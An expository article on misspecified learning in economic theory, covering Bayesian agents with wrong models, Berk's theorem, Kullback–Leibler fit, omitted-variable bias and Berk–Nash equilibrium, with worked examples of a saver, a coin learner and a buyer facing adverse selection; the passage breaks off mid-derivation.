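# Misspecified learning in economics: how simple models of a complex world produce biased behaviour

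## What it means to learn with a wrong model

In economic theory, misspecified learning means learning from experience with a model that rules out the truth. A person has a simple model of how her world works, uses data to estimate its unknown parameters, and then makes the best choice she can given her estimates. Since no parameter values would make the model correct, some of her errors can persist however much experience she gains. Economists have used the idea to explain lasting mistakes in saving, job search, pricing and forecasting, where they more usually assume that people understand the world they act in.

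In *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, Esponda and Pouzo (2016) analyse what happens to a saver who divides her income each year between spending and investment. Next year's income depends on how much she invested and on business conditions, which vary from year to year. Her urge to spend also varies. She does not know how strongly income responds to investment, so she estimates the response from her own past, but she overlooks that good returns tend to coincide with a stronger urge to spend.

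When her urge to spend is strong, she invests a small share of her income. Conditions happen to be good, so the next year's income is high for the little she put in. When the urge is weak, she invests a large share, but conditions are poor and the result disappoints. She thinks these conditions are unrelated to how much she invests, so the relationship between investment and income that best fits her record is too weak. She concludes that investment pays less than it does, and she invests too little whether the urge is strong or weak. Another twenty years of data would not help her, because they would show the same pattern.

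The saver's pessimism results from the link she overlooked, not from an assumption that she is pessimistic. If the link were reversed, so that good conditions came when she had little wish to spend, the same model would lead her to overestimate the return and invest too much.

### Models, priors and Bayes' rule

The *data-generating process* is the true probability law that produces what the saver observes. It gives the probability of each possible income next year, given the amount she invests and the state of her urge to spend. Her *model* is a family of probability laws she considers possible, and a *parameter* is an unknown number that helps identify one member of the family. The two parameters here are a baseline level of income and the response of income to investment. A model with only a few parameters, chosen for its simplicity, is a *parsimonious parametric model*.

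Her *prior* is the weight she puts on each parameter value before she sees any data. *Bayes' rule* is the standard way to revise those weights. She multiplies the weight on each value by the probability of what she has just observed if that value were true, then rescales the weights to add up to one.

Suppose a coin is fair, but the person tossing it is sure that it lands heads either 60 or 90 per cent of the time. She gives each possibility half the weight. The first toss lands heads. The new weights are 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, which rescale to 40 and 60 per cent. The second toss lands tails, and the weights move to about 73 and 27 per cent. She has updated the weights correctly, but she gave the fair coin a weight of zero at the start, and zero times anything is zero, so no run of tosses can make her consider it. In the long run she will become almost certain that the coin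 lands heads 60 per cent of the time, which is the better fit of the two in a sense that the statistician Robert Berk made exact in 1966.

Let $Q$ be the data-generating process and $Q_\theta$ the law the model gives at parameter value $\theta$. The model is *correctly specified* if $Q = Q_\theta$ for some $\theta$, and *misspecified* otherwise. The saver's model is misspecified because business conditions are independent of her urge to spend under every law she considers, but not under the true law.

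Misspecification is different from uncertainty or a bad initial guess. A saver with a correctly specified model might begin by putting nearly all her weight on a return that is far too low, but informative data would still pull her towards the truth. The general treatment in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) also limits how wrong a model can be, by requiring that at least one parameter value give positive probability to everything that can actually happen. A misspecified saver therefore sees only incomes that her model allows, but in patterns that it gets wrong.

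### A competent agent with one fault

The saver uses all her data, updates by Bayes' rule, and invests the amount that is best for her given her beliefs, looking ahead to later years. Her only fault is in the set of possibilities she considers. Economists model her this way so that any error she makes must come from that set.

This is a demanding picture of a human being, and Esponda and Pouzo do not expect ordinary savers to run the algorithms that solve such problems. They defend optimisation as a useful way for a researcher to describe someone who weighs the present against the future. In a later survey, *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), they point out that many of their results also hold for people who follow some other rule of choice, as long as the rule responds to beliefs in a sufficiently regular way.

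The usual benchmark is *rational expectations*, the assumption that people's beliefs match the data-generating process. John Muth proposed it in 1961, and it became the foundation of modern macroeconomics. Muth meant it as an approximate description of the outcome of learning, whatever the learning process, and not as an account of how people think. It is also convenient, because economists who adopt it can derive beliefs from the rest of the theory instead of specifying them separately.

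Muth left open how people come to hold rational expectations. A theory of misspecified learning describes that process, so we can ask when learning leads to rational expectations. Esponda and Pouzo prove that it does if the saver's model is correctly specified and the data are rich enough to single out one probability law for every choice open to her. In steady state, she then behaves as if she had known the truth all along. Rational expectations is therefore a special case, and it serves as the benchmark for the others. The saver's bias is the difference between what she invests and what she would invest if she knew the data-generating process.

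### Why study such people

One of the two reasons Esponda and Pouzo give for studying misspecified agents is realism. The world is complicated, so people who are unsure how it works naturally represent their uncertainty with simple parametric models, which will probably be wrong. Esponda and Pouzo remark that most economists accept that the simplifying assumptions in their own models are often false, yet assume that the people in those models have a correct view of everything. People may also end up with a wrong model because they use rules of thumb, because paying attention takes effort, or because a model with too many parameters carries statistical risks.

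The other reason is that a misspecified model can explain how a bias arises from features of the environment. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, start from evidence that many systematic mistakes persist with experience. An error that remains after years of feedback is much harder to reconcile with a learner whose model is correct than a beginner's error is. They add that the direction of the bias is often not obvious without analysis, because a person's choices affect the feedback she gets, which then affects her choices. The saver is a mild example. An economist who simply assumed that she was a pessimist could not say when she should become an optimist, whereas the overlooked link gives an answer and could in principle be measured.

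In their survey, Esponda and Pouzo distinguish models that people adopt as simplifications from models that encode a psychological error. For example, someone may face an income tax whose marginal rate, the rate on the next unit earned, rises with income. The schedule is long and tedious, so she treats it as one flat rate, which could easily be a deliberate shortcut. She then responds to her average rate, which is lower than her marginal rate, and works more than she would if she had read the schedule properly.

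An instructor with a wrong model can misjudge the effects of praise and criticism. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this example in 1973, and Esponda and Pouzo formalised it. A student performs twice, the two performances are independent, and nothing the instructor says between them has any effect. The instructor praises good first performances and criticises bad ones. An unusually good performance tends to be followed by a worse one, and an unusually bad one by a better one, because the first was unusual. The instructor's model leaves out this effect, called regression to the mean. He expects the second performance to equal the first, plus some effect of what he said. He therefore learns from the data, correctly given his model, that criticism helps and praise harms.

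The mathematics is the same for the taxpayer and the instructor, but the taxpayer may know that her flat rate is an approximation, whereas the instructor has no idea that he is missing anything. If she does know, she might check the rate now and then or leave some margin for error. The standard theory rules this out because its agents never consider that their model might be wrong. Esponda and Pouzo concede that this assumption suits an unrecognised bias better than a conscious simplification. This is slightly awkward for the argument from realism, because the people it describes most naturally are also the most likely to doubt their models, which the theory does not allow.

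### Three approaches, and a word with two uses

Economists can model people's errors in at least three ways. The approach described so far yields an *endogenous bias*. The economist specifies the agent's model and environment, then derives the systematic error from what the agent learns. With an *assumed bias*, the economist writes the error directly into beliefs or updating, for instance by assuming that the saver always underestimates the return on investment by a tenth. With a *robustness preference*, which Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought into macroeconomics, the agent suspects that her model is wrong and favours choices that will do tolerably well if it is.

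The word "primitive" has two nearly opposite senses in the original papers. When Esponda and Pouzo write that biases arise as a function of the primitives, they mean features of the environment, such as the link between good returns and the urge to spend. Elsewhere, a bias "taken as a primitive" is one that the economist has put in by hand. Esponda and Pouzo use both senses, since they also describe the misspecified model itself as a primitive in a footnote. The footnote is fair, because an economist who derives the saver's pessimism still has to assume that she overlooks the link. The assumption is now about which possibilities she considers rather than what she believes about the return, and how much is gained by this change is an open question.

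### From Hahn to the framework of 2016

The idea that people might settle on a false theory is about as old as rational expectations macroeconomics. In his inaugural lecture, *On the notion of equilibrium in economics*, Hahn (1973) proposed that an economy is in equilibrium when the messages people receive no longer lead them to change their theories or the way they act on them. This definition does not require the theories to be true. Hahn returned to the subject in a lecture in Edinburgh, and *Information, Dynamics and Equilibrium* (Hahn, 1987) uses examples with Bayesian learners to argue that the equilibrium an economy reaches will generally depend on its history.

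Also in 1973, Kenneth Arrow and Jerry Green wrote unpublished notes on Bayesian learners. They distinguished the game people are playing from the game they think they are playing. They asked when an equilibrium would exist, what it would be like, and whether learning could lead people to it if they started elsewhere. Their equilibrium required the whole distribution of outcomes, not just the average, to match what people anticipated. They did not prove that such equilibria exist or that learning leads to them.

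In 1975, Alan Kirman analysed two competing firms that learn with a wrong model of their market, in which the demand for a firm's product does not depend on what its rival does. Each firm keeps re-estimating its own demand and makes the choice it expects to be most profitable in the next period. Bischi, Chiarella and Kopel (2004), in *The Long Run Outcomes and Global Dynamics of a Duopoly Game*, report Kirman's finding that the firms' beliefs can lead the market to an outcome other than the true equilibrium, and that this outcome can depend on where they started. Kirman's summary was that "the model learns from the agents". The firms act on their mistaken view, their actions move the market, and the resulting data fit that view. Bischi and colleagues themselves studied firms that misjudge the size of total demand and learn only about each other's output. They found that such errors can create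 resting points that do not exist when firms know the demand, and that everyone taken together can be worse off there.

Learning with a wrong model may never converge. *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles* (Nyarko, 1991) gives an example of a seller with a mistaken view of demand who never settles on a price. Whichever price the seller sticks to, the resulting sales eventually make another price look better.

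Sargent's 1999 book, summarised in Sargent and Söderström's *The conquest of American inflation* (2000), describes a central bank that learns with a wrong model of the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In his account, the true economy obeys the natural-rate theory, in which inflation lowers unemployment only while people do not expect it. The policymakers do not know this, so they treat the curve as a lasting trade-off, re-estimating it as new data arrive and resetting their inflation target to match. In the long run, their estimates and the public's reaction can come to support each other, so that the data give the bank no reason to change its mind. But if the bank discounts old data, a temporary disturbance can shift its estimates enough to make it bring inflation down. Sargent and Söderström interpret the American inflation of the 1970s, and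 its fall under the Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker, partly in this way. QuantEcon's *The Lost Conquest*, a lecture based on 2025 work by Sargent and Williams, applies the same tools to the inflation of the 2020s.

Two other lines of work contributed to the general theory. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, game theorists developed self-confirming equilibrium, in which people are right about everything they observe but may be wrong about what would happen if they acted differently. Such people can have a good model but lack the data to correct a mistake. In the 2000s, other researchers built particular errors into the definition of equilibrium, such as a failure to see that other people's actions reveal what they know. These definitions described behaviour in equilibrium but did not derive the error from a process of learning.

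Esponda and Pouzo say that earlier work lacked a systematic link with statistics. Berk's result on learning with a wrong model was seven years old when Arrow and Green wrote their notes, but it dealt with data that don't depend on what the learner does, and an economic agent's choices usually affect what she sees. Esponda and Pouzo made the link in 2016 with Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which people's choices are optimal given their beliefs, and those beliefs are the ones within their models that best fit the data the choices produce. The definition covers one person or many, and it includes self-confirming equilibrium and several of the error-specific definitions as special cases. They also proved that if the behaviour of people who learn this way settles down, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium. In the same year they extended the idea to decisions like the saver's, in which what a person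 does today changes the circumstances she faces tomorrow.

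## Where beliefs settle when the data do not depend on choices

The person who considered only a 60 or a 90 per cent chance of heads for her fair coin became almost certain that the chance was 60 per cent, which fitted the data better. Her beliefs and actions could not affect how the coin landed, which makes it easier to work out where her beliefs settle.

### Measuring fit

Suppose that each observation comes independently from the data-generating process $Q$, under which outcome $y$ has probability $q(y)$. At parameter value $\theta$, the model gives the same outcome probability $q_\theta(y)$. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between them is

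$$KL(Q\,\|\,Q_\theta)=\sum_y q(y)\,\log\frac{q(y)}{q_\theta(y)},$$

with natural logarithms, and with an integral in place of the sum if outcomes are continuous. It is the average log-likelihood ratio of the truth to the model, with each outcome counted as often as it really occurs. It is zero if the two laws are identical and positive otherwise.

Unlike an ordinary distance, the divergence can change when the truth and the model's value are swapped. If a coin's true chance of heads is 0.5 and the model's value is 0.9, the divergence is 0.51, but swapping the two values gives 0.37. A value closer to the truth can also fit worse than one further away. When the true chance is 0.9, a model value of 0.99 fits about four times as badly as 0.8 (0.144 against 0.037), because it gives tails a chance of only 0.01 when the true chance is 0.1. If a model gives zero probability to something that does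 happen, the divergence is infinite.

Bayes' rule leads to this measure of fit because it multiplies probabilities. After $t$ observations $Y_1,\dots,Y_t$, the weight on one parameter value relative to another is the ratio of their starting weights times the ratio of the probabilities they give to the whole record. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and dividing by $t$ turns the sum into an average. By the law of large numbers, that average settles down:

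$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{q_\theta(Y_i)}{q(Y_i)}\;\longrightarrow\;-KL(Q\,\|\,Q_\theta).$$

So if one value's divergence is 0.07 smaller than another's, the log odds in its favour grow by about 0.07 per observation. The learner does not need to know $q$, since it cancels when she compares two values. She just applies Bayes' rule, which in the long run ranks her parameter values by their divergence from a truth she has never considered.

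### Berk's theorem

Berk (1966) proved in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that belief eventually concentrates on the best-fitting parameters, the values with the smallest divergence. Esponda and Pouzo's survey gives a version that includes the speed of convergence. Let $C$ be any closed set of parameter values that excludes the best-fitting ones, and let $\rho_C$ be the gap in fit between the best value in $C$ and the best in the whole model. The weight on $C$ then shrinks roughly like $e^{-t\rho_C}$, or faster.

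To see why, let $\hat K_t(\theta)$ be the average log-likelihood ratio of the truth to the model over the first $t$ observations. Bayes' rule makes the weight on $C$

$$\mu_t(C)=\frac{\int_C e^{-t\hat K_t(\theta)}\,\mu_0(d\theta)}{\int_\Theta e^{-t\hat K_t(\theta)}\,\mu_0(d\theta)},$$

where $\mu_0$ is the prior and $\Theta$ is the set of all parameter values. For large $t$, $\hat K_t(\theta)$ is close to the true divergence at every $\theta$ at once. Write $K_{\min}$ for the smallest divergence in the model. Every value in $C$ has a divergence of at least $K_{\min}+\rho_C$, so the numerator is at most about $e^{-t(K_{\min}+\rho_C)}$.

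The denominator shrinks more slowly. Some values fit within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and the prior puts positive weight $p_\varepsilon$ on them, so the denominator is at least about $p_\varepsilon e^{-t(K_{\min}+\varepsilon)}$. The ratio is therefore at most about $e^{-t(\rho_C-\varepsilon)}/p_\varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like, the rate of decline comes as close as we like to the gap in fit, $\rho_C$. The prior affects only the constant factor $1/p_\varepsilon$, so it can delay the result but cannot change where belief ends up.

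This argument holds even when the best fit is poor. The speed at which beliefs settle depends on how much better the best value fits than its rivals, not on how far it is from the truth. A learner whose options are all poor can therefore become certain of the best one as quickly as a learner with a correct model becomes certain of the truth.

### A coin with four allowed values

Esponda and Pouzo illustrate the theorem with a fair coin and a learner who considers only four possible probabilities of heads: 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. For a fair coin, the divergence simplifies to $-\tfrac12\log[4\theta(1-\theta)]$. The table shows the divergence for each probability, and the learner's beliefs if she starts with equal weights and exactly half of the tosses land heads.

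| Allowed chance of heads | Divergence from 0.5 | Weight after 20 tosses | Weight after 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.144 | 6.3% | under 0.001% |
| 0.3 | 0.087 | 19.5% | 0.13% |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | 74.2% | 99.87% |
| 0.9 | 0.511 | under 0.01% | practically zero |

After 100 tosses, half of them heads, she is more than 99.8 per cent sure that the coin favours heads. If she had initially thought 0.3 was a thousand times as likely as 0.6, about 100 more tosses would have offset that belief.

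Real tosses rarely split evenly, so luck matters early on. After 100 tosses, the learner will favour 0.3 over 0.6 if 44 or fewer land heads, which happens about 14 per cent of the time. After 1,000 tosses, the chance that she favours 0.3 is below one in a thousand. One reason Esponda and colleagues give for studying the long run is that early behaviour depends more on random draws, and systematic patterns emerge later.

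### When two values fit equally well

Suppose instead that she allows only two probabilities of heads, 0.25 and 0.75. Both fit a fair coin equally badly, so Berk's theorem implies only that she will keep putting all her belief on these two values, which was true from the start. Each head multiplies her odds on 0.75 by three, and each tail divides them by three. The log odds therefore move up or down by the same amount with equal probability, so they follow a random walk with no drift.

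Such a walk reaches every level, however high or low, and returns to zero infinitely often, so the learner's beliefs never settle. She swings between near-certainty that the coin favours heads and near-certainty that it favours tails. She is always certain to change her mind again, but the average wait until she does is infinite. She is rarely undecided, because a lead of five heads is enough to make her 99.6 per cent sure of 0.75. After 10,000 tosses, the chance that she is more than 90 per cent sure of one value or the other is about 98 per cent.

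The truth lies halfway between her two values, so she would predict heads correctly if she gave them equal weight. Under Bayes' rule, however, her beliefs do not settle there. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2025) studies a learner who moves only a fraction of the way from her current belief to the Bayesian one, and reduces that fraction as data accumulate. Suppose she puts 90 per cent on 0.75. A head would take a Bayesian to about 96 per cent and a tail to 75 per cent, so the average is about 86 per cent, below her current 90. A learner who takes small enough steps follows this average back towards equal weights.

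Bervoets and colleagues prove that the cautious learner's predictions converge to the truth whenever some weighted mixture of the laws she allows equals the truth. She would therefore also predict correctly with the four allowed values, where the Bayesian settles on 0.6. She could not if she allowed only 0.6 and 0.9, because no mixture of them gives 0.5. If she instead discounted every toss by the same factor inside Bayes' rule, the random walk would take smaller steps but still never settle.

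This complicates the idea that a learner's error comes only from her model. With the four-valued coin, the error comes from her model and Bayes' rule together, because a learner with the same model and a supposedly worse rule would forecast better. The cautious rule is plausible, since Bervoets and colleagues cite a review of experimental evidence that people react less to new information the more they already have.

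Parameter values can also tie because they predict exactly the same data for different reasons. In an example from *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin 2026), a worker with a disappointing career learns about her ability and her circumstances, such as the quality of her team. Zero ability would explain her record perfectly, whatever her circumstances, and so would positive ability with circumstances at the one value that exactly cancels it. No amount of data can separate these explanations, but in the long run she blames only her ability.

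The worker's beliefs settle on zero ability because many more values near that explanation fit the data almost perfectly. If we plot ability against circumstances, the values with zero ability form a line, and the other explanation is a single point. After $t$ observations, the values still consistent with the data lie within about $1/\sqrt t$ of the line or the point. They form a strip around the line, whose area shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$, and a disc around the point, whose area shrinks like $1/t$. With a smooth prior, weight is roughly proportional to area, so the disc's share of the total goes to zero, but only slowly, like $1/\sqrt t$, because both explanations fit equally well. The worker's model is correct, but Jin's result also covers misspecified models.

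### Maximum likelihood and regression

Learners who do not use Bayes' rule can settle on the same best-fitting parameter value. *Maximum likelihood* chooses the parameter value that makes the observed data most probable. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (Fortunati, Gini and colleagues, 2017) credits Peter Huber with describing in 1967 how this method behaves when the model is wrong, and Hirotugu Akaike with pointing out the connection with the Kullback–Leibler divergence five years later. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (White, 1982) combined these ideas in a single framework. Under suitable conditions, if one parameter value fits best, the estimate converges to it. Statisticians often call this value the pseudo-true parameter. White warned that it need not equal the quantity the researcher wants to know, and that the usual statistical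 tests are invalid when the model is wrong.

Regression is the most familiar case. Suppose that a learner believes $Y$ equals $a+bX$ plus normally distributed noise of fixed variance $s^2$, and wants to learn $a$ and $b$. Her model gives each observation a log-likelihood equal to a constant minus $(Y-a-bX)^2/2s^2$. The best-fitting parameters are therefore the ones that minimise the average squared error, whatever the true relationship looks like. In other words, the best fit is the least-squares line, with slope

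$$b^*=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}.$$

Now suppose that the truth is $Y=\alpha+\beta X+\gamma Z+\text{noise}$, where the noise is unrelated to $X$, and the learner leaves out $Z$. Substituting the truth into the slope gives

$$b^*=\beta+\gamma\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}.$$

The second term, the *omitted-variable bias*, is the effect of the missing variable $Z$ on $Y$ multiplied by the amount $Z$ tends to change when $X$ rises by one. It is zero if $Z$ has no effect on $Y$ or is uncorrelated with $X$. Otherwise its sign is the product of the signs of $\gamma$ and the correlation, so an economist who knows both signs can predict whether the learner will overestimate or underestimate $\beta$. This bias also explains the saver's pessimism about investment.

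An analyst studies a firm's past prices and sales but ignores the price its rival charged. A $1 increase in the firm's price reduces its sales by two units, and a $1 increase in the rival's price raises them by one. Both prices follow the cost of raw materials, so when the firm's price is $1 higher, the rival's is on average 80 cents higher. The analyst's estimate of how the firm's price affects its sales converges to $-2+1\times0.8=-1.2$ units per dollar, so she concludes that customers are less sensitive to price than they are.

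Her line may still forecast sales well. As long as the two prices keep moving together, sales fall by 1.2 units on average when the firm's price rises by a dollar. Her error shows only if the firm raises its price and the rival does not. A person who omits a variable can therefore predict well and still be badly wrong about the effect of her own actions.

### The best fit may not earn the most

The Kullback–Leibler divergence does not depend on how the learner will use her beliefs, whereas the most profitable false belief depends on the bet she faces. Suppose that the learner with four allowed values can pay 55 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the next toss lands heads. At her long-run belief of 0.6 she thinks the ticket is worth 60 cents, so she buys it and loses five cents on average. If she believed 0.3, which fits much worse, she would refuse and lose nothing. At a price of 45 cents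 the ranking reverses, because buying is now profitable on average and she would buy only if she believed 0.6 or 0.9.

Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, compared two ways of using data to make a decision. A decision-maker can estimate the parameters by maximum likelihood and then make the best decision given the estimates, or she can pick the parameter values that would have led to the best decisions on past data. If the model is wrong, both methods can leave a loss that remains however much data she has, and the loss from estimating first is at least as large as the loss from the other method. If the model is correct, both losses vanish, and estimating first does better with enough data.

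A learner who never doubts her model therefore has good reason to aim for statistical fit, since that would be the better method if her model were correct. But an economist cannot defend the learner's long-run belief as the most useful one available to her.

### Conditions for the result

The theorem describes a limit, and how quickly beliefs approach it depends on how much better one value fits than the other. In a typical run, 0.6 becomes a hundred times as likely as 0.3 after about 70 tosses. If the learner were choosing between 0.6 and 0.41 instead, 0.41 would fit slightly better, and she would need about 1,200 tosses to favour it by the same margin. People who face a decision only a few dozen times in their lives may never get near the limit.

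Esponda and Pouzo's version also requires the set of parameter values to be compact. For a set of numbers, this means that it is bounded and includes its boundary points. Suppose the learner allows every chance of heads above 0.6, up to 0.9. Her belief concentrates ever closer to 0.6, but the model excludes 0.6 itself, so it has no best-fitting parameter. Compactness and the assumption that probabilities change continuously with the parameter together ensure that the law of large numbers holds for all parameter values at once.

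The prior must cover the whole set. If the learner with four allowed values gave 0.6 no weight, her belief would settle on 0.3. An older theorem by Joseph Doob allows any prior, but it guarantees that the learner will find the truth only if the truth lies outside a set of parameter values to which her prior gives no weight. As the lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) point out, this set can be large. For someone who is certain of one value from the start, it includes every other value. The theorem does not help with misspecified models either, since their users give the truth no weight.

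In models with infinitely many parameters, a prior that covers the set may not be enough. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) describes a learner who estimates the probability of every positive whole number. Her prior gives some weight to every neighbourhood of the truth, but she still becomes certain of a wrong answer. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends Berk's theorem to models of this size, with extra conditions on the prior and on the complexity of the model. Economists usually give their agents models with only a few parameters, so this problem seldom arises.

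## When the agent's own choices produce the data

In most economic decisions, unlike in a coin toss, what the learner believes affects the data she sees. For example, a buyer's beliefs affect how much she offers. If she offers little, she sees only the goods that sellers will part with cheaply, and those goods in turn affect her beliefs. To predict what she will eventually believe and do, we have to find a belief and a choice that support each other.

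### A buyer who overlooks selection

Ignacio Esponda described such a buyer in 2008, and Esponda and Pouzo use her as an example in their survey. Each period she makes one offer to a new seller, who knows what his good is worth to him and accepts any offer of at least that much. She finds out what a good is worth to her only if she buys it. Goods that sellers value more are also worth more to her, so a low offer brings her only the worse goods, an effect economists call *adverse selection*.

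Suppose that the seller's value $S$ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and that the same good is worth $S+0.3$ to the buyer. If she offers $a$, sellers accept with probability $a$. The goods she buys are worth $a/2$ to their sellers on average, and therefore $a/2+0.3$ to her. Her expected profit is

$$a\left(\frac a2+0.3-a\right)=0.3a-\frac{a^2}{2},$$

which is highest at an offer of 0.3, where she earns 0.045 per period.

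The buyer knows how often sellers accept each offer, but she believes a good's value to her is unrelated to its value to the seller. She therefore expects the same unknown distribution of values whatever she offers. If she always offers $a$, the best-fitting distribution is that of the goods she buys, so she comes to believe goods are worth $m=a/2+0.3$ on average. She then thinks an offer of $a'$ would earn $a'(m-a')$, which is highest at $a'=m/2$.

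Her offer stops changing when it is the best one given the belief it produces:

$$a=\frac12\left(\frac a2+0.3\right),\qquad\text{so}\qquad a=0.2,\quad m=0.4.$$

At an offer of 0.2, she buys goods worth between 0.3 and 0.5, which average 0.4, as she expects. She earns 0.040 per period instead of 0.045.

| Offer | Profit she expects, believing goods are worth 0.4 | True expected profit |
|---|---|---|
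| 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 0.030 | 0.045 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.040 |

The buyer's expectation is correct at 0.2, the only offer for which she has data. She expects that with a higher offer she would buy more often and pay more each time, but unlike an informed buyer, she doesn't expect to get better goods, so she offers too little.

Even if she started at the informed price of 0.3, she would not stay there. After many offers at 0.3, she would believe that goods are worth 0.45 and cut her offer to 0.225. The goods she then bought would be worth about 0.41 on average, so if she judged by these alone, she would cut her offer again, to about 0.206. Each cut excludes the best of the goods she had been buying, which seems to justify another cut.

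Whether a buyer who ignores selection offers too much or too little depends on what she can observe. In their 2016 paper, Esponda and Pouzo compare the buyer above with one who has the same model but also learns the value of the goods she fails to buy. This second buyer's data cover all goods, which are worth 0.8 on average in our example, so she offers 0.4, which is too much. Her profit is again 0.040. Her behaviour matches fully cursed equilibrium, a concept Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2005.

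### The two conditions of Berk–Nash equilibrium

The general definition describes a person who faces the same decision repeatedly. (The saver's investment changes her income next year, so her problem needs an extended version.) Let $Q(\cdot\mid a)$ be the true distribution of outcomes after action $a$, and $Q_\theta(\cdot\mid a)$ the distribution her model gives at parameter value $\theta$. Let $\sigma(a)$ be the share of periods in which she takes action $a$. The fit of $\theta$ is now an average over her actions, weighted by how often she takes them:

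$$K(\theta,\sigma)=\sum_a \sigma(a)\,KL\big(Q(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot\mid a)\big).$$

The shares $\sigma$ are a *Berk–Nash equilibrium* if there is a belief $\mu$ about the parameters that meets two conditions:

1. Every action she takes with positive frequency maximises her expected payoff given $\mu$.
2. The belief $\mu$ gives weight only to parameter values that minimise $K(\theta,\sigma)$.

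Actions she never takes have no weight in $K$, so she can believe anything about them that her model allows. The buyer's offer of 0.2 meets both conditions. When she considers a different offer, she keeps her belief about quality fixed, although making that offer would eventually change it.

In a *Nash equilibrium*, the standard concept of game theory, people's choices are also optimal given their beliefs, but those beliefs must be correct. For a single buyer, this means offering 0.3. *Self-confirming equilibrium* requires her to be right only about the results of the actions she takes. Esponda and Pouzo showed that a Berk–Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium if the model contains the truth and the data determine a single probability law for every possible action. If the model contains the truth but the data don't determine what untried actions would do, it is a self-confirming equilibrium.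 If the model is misspecified, people can also be wrong about the results of actions they take regularly.

The buyer is a borderline case. If she sees only whether sellers accept and what her purchases are worth, she is right about everything she observes at 0.2, so her offer is also a self-confirming equilibrium. That would no longer hold if she had to experiment. If someone made her offer 0.6 in one period out of ten, the goods she bought in those periods would be worth 0.6 on average, and a buyer who allowed for a link between price and quality would soon discover it. This buyer pools all her purchases, so she still does not learn that higher offers bring better goods. Her estimate of the average value only rises to about 0.46, and she offers about 0.23 in the other nine periods.

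### What the convergence theorem establishes

The main theorem shows that if the behaviour of people who learn in this way settles down, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The proof has two steps.

First, suppose that the shares of her actions settle at $\sigma$. Each observation adds a term to the log-likelihood ratio between the truth and parameter value $\theta$. The expected size of this term depends on the action she took, so its long-run average is $K(\theta,\sigma)$. The observations are not independent, because each action depends on earlier results. But given the action, the gap between the term and its expected size is pure chance, and these gaps average out. Her belief then concentrates on the best-fitting values, as in Berk's theorem.

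The second step uses the fact that if an action is optimal under every belief in a sequence, it is also optimal under the belief that the sequence approaches. An action that she settles on must therefore be optimal given a belief that best fits the data the action produces, which is the definition of equilibrium. In the original proof, Esponda and Pouzo also added a small random shock to each action's payoff in every period, so that the probability of each choice would change smoothly with beliefs.

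The theorem is most reliable for ruling outcomes out, since learning cannot end at a choice that is not an equilibrium. It does not imply that behaviour settles down, or that it is equally likely to settle on any equilibrium. There is a partial converse. Under a condition on ties that the next part explains, learning can lead to any equilibrium of the version with payoff shocks, provided that people start with suitable beliefs and make mistakes that may be large at first but die out over time. This does not show that ordinary learners would reach each equilibrium.

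Esponda and Pouzo also proved that an equilibrium always exists when the sets of actions and outcomes are finite, as long as the agent's model does not rule out outcomes that can happen. An example shows why they need this condition. Action A succeeds a quarter of the time and action B three quarters of the time. The agent believes that either A never succeeds and B succeeds three quarters of the time, or each succeeds a quarter of the time. Given her payoffs, she would choose A in the first case and B in the second.

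If she always chose B, the belief that A never succeeds would fit perfectly, and she would want to switch to A. If she chose A even occasionally, one success would permanently disprove that belief, and she would want to choose B. So no pattern of choice is an equilibrium. Yet after a single success with A she will choose B for ever, even though that is not an equilibrium. When a model treats an event as impossible and it happens, even a single occurrence long ago has unlimited influence on the agent's beliefs.

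### Ties between beliefs, and patience

Several parameter values may fit the data equally well. This does no harm if they make the same predictions for every action the person takes, a condition called *weak identification*. Their predictions may still differ for actions the person has not tried.

The condition fails for the learner whose belief about a fair coin swings forever between a 25 and a 75 per cent chance of heads, because the two values give different predictions. Suppose she can bet on heads or tails to win a dollar, or take 60 cents for certain. When she is nearly sure of 75 per cent, she bets on heads, and when she is nearly sure of 25 per cent, she bets on tails. In the long run, she almost never takes the 60 cents. But no single belief can justify both bets, because each is worth making only if its side has at least a 60 per cent chance, and heads and tails cannot both have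 that.

For such cases, Esponda and colleagues use a broader definition of equilibrium, in which a different best-fitting belief may justify each action. They show that whenever the shares of actions converge, the limit is an equilibrium in this broader sense. Under weak identification, the limit is also a Berk–Nash equilibrium, even if the person keeps switching between actions.

Weak identification matters more if people are patient. The definition requires each action to be best for the current period alone, but a patient person may accept a loss now to learn something useful for later. Let $U(a)$ be the current payoff she expects from action $a$, $W(\mu)$ the value of facing the future with belief $\mu$, and $\delta$ the weight she puts on the future. Suppose that her belief has settled at $\mu$ and she prefers $a$ to some other action $a'$. Under weak identification, all the parameter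 values she still considers predict the same results for $a$, so those results cannot change her belief. Action $a'$ might change it to some $\mu'$. Her preference for $a$ then means that

$$U(a)+\delta W(\mu)\;\geq\;U(a')+\delta\,E[W(\mu')]\;\geq\;U(a')+\delta W(\mu).$$

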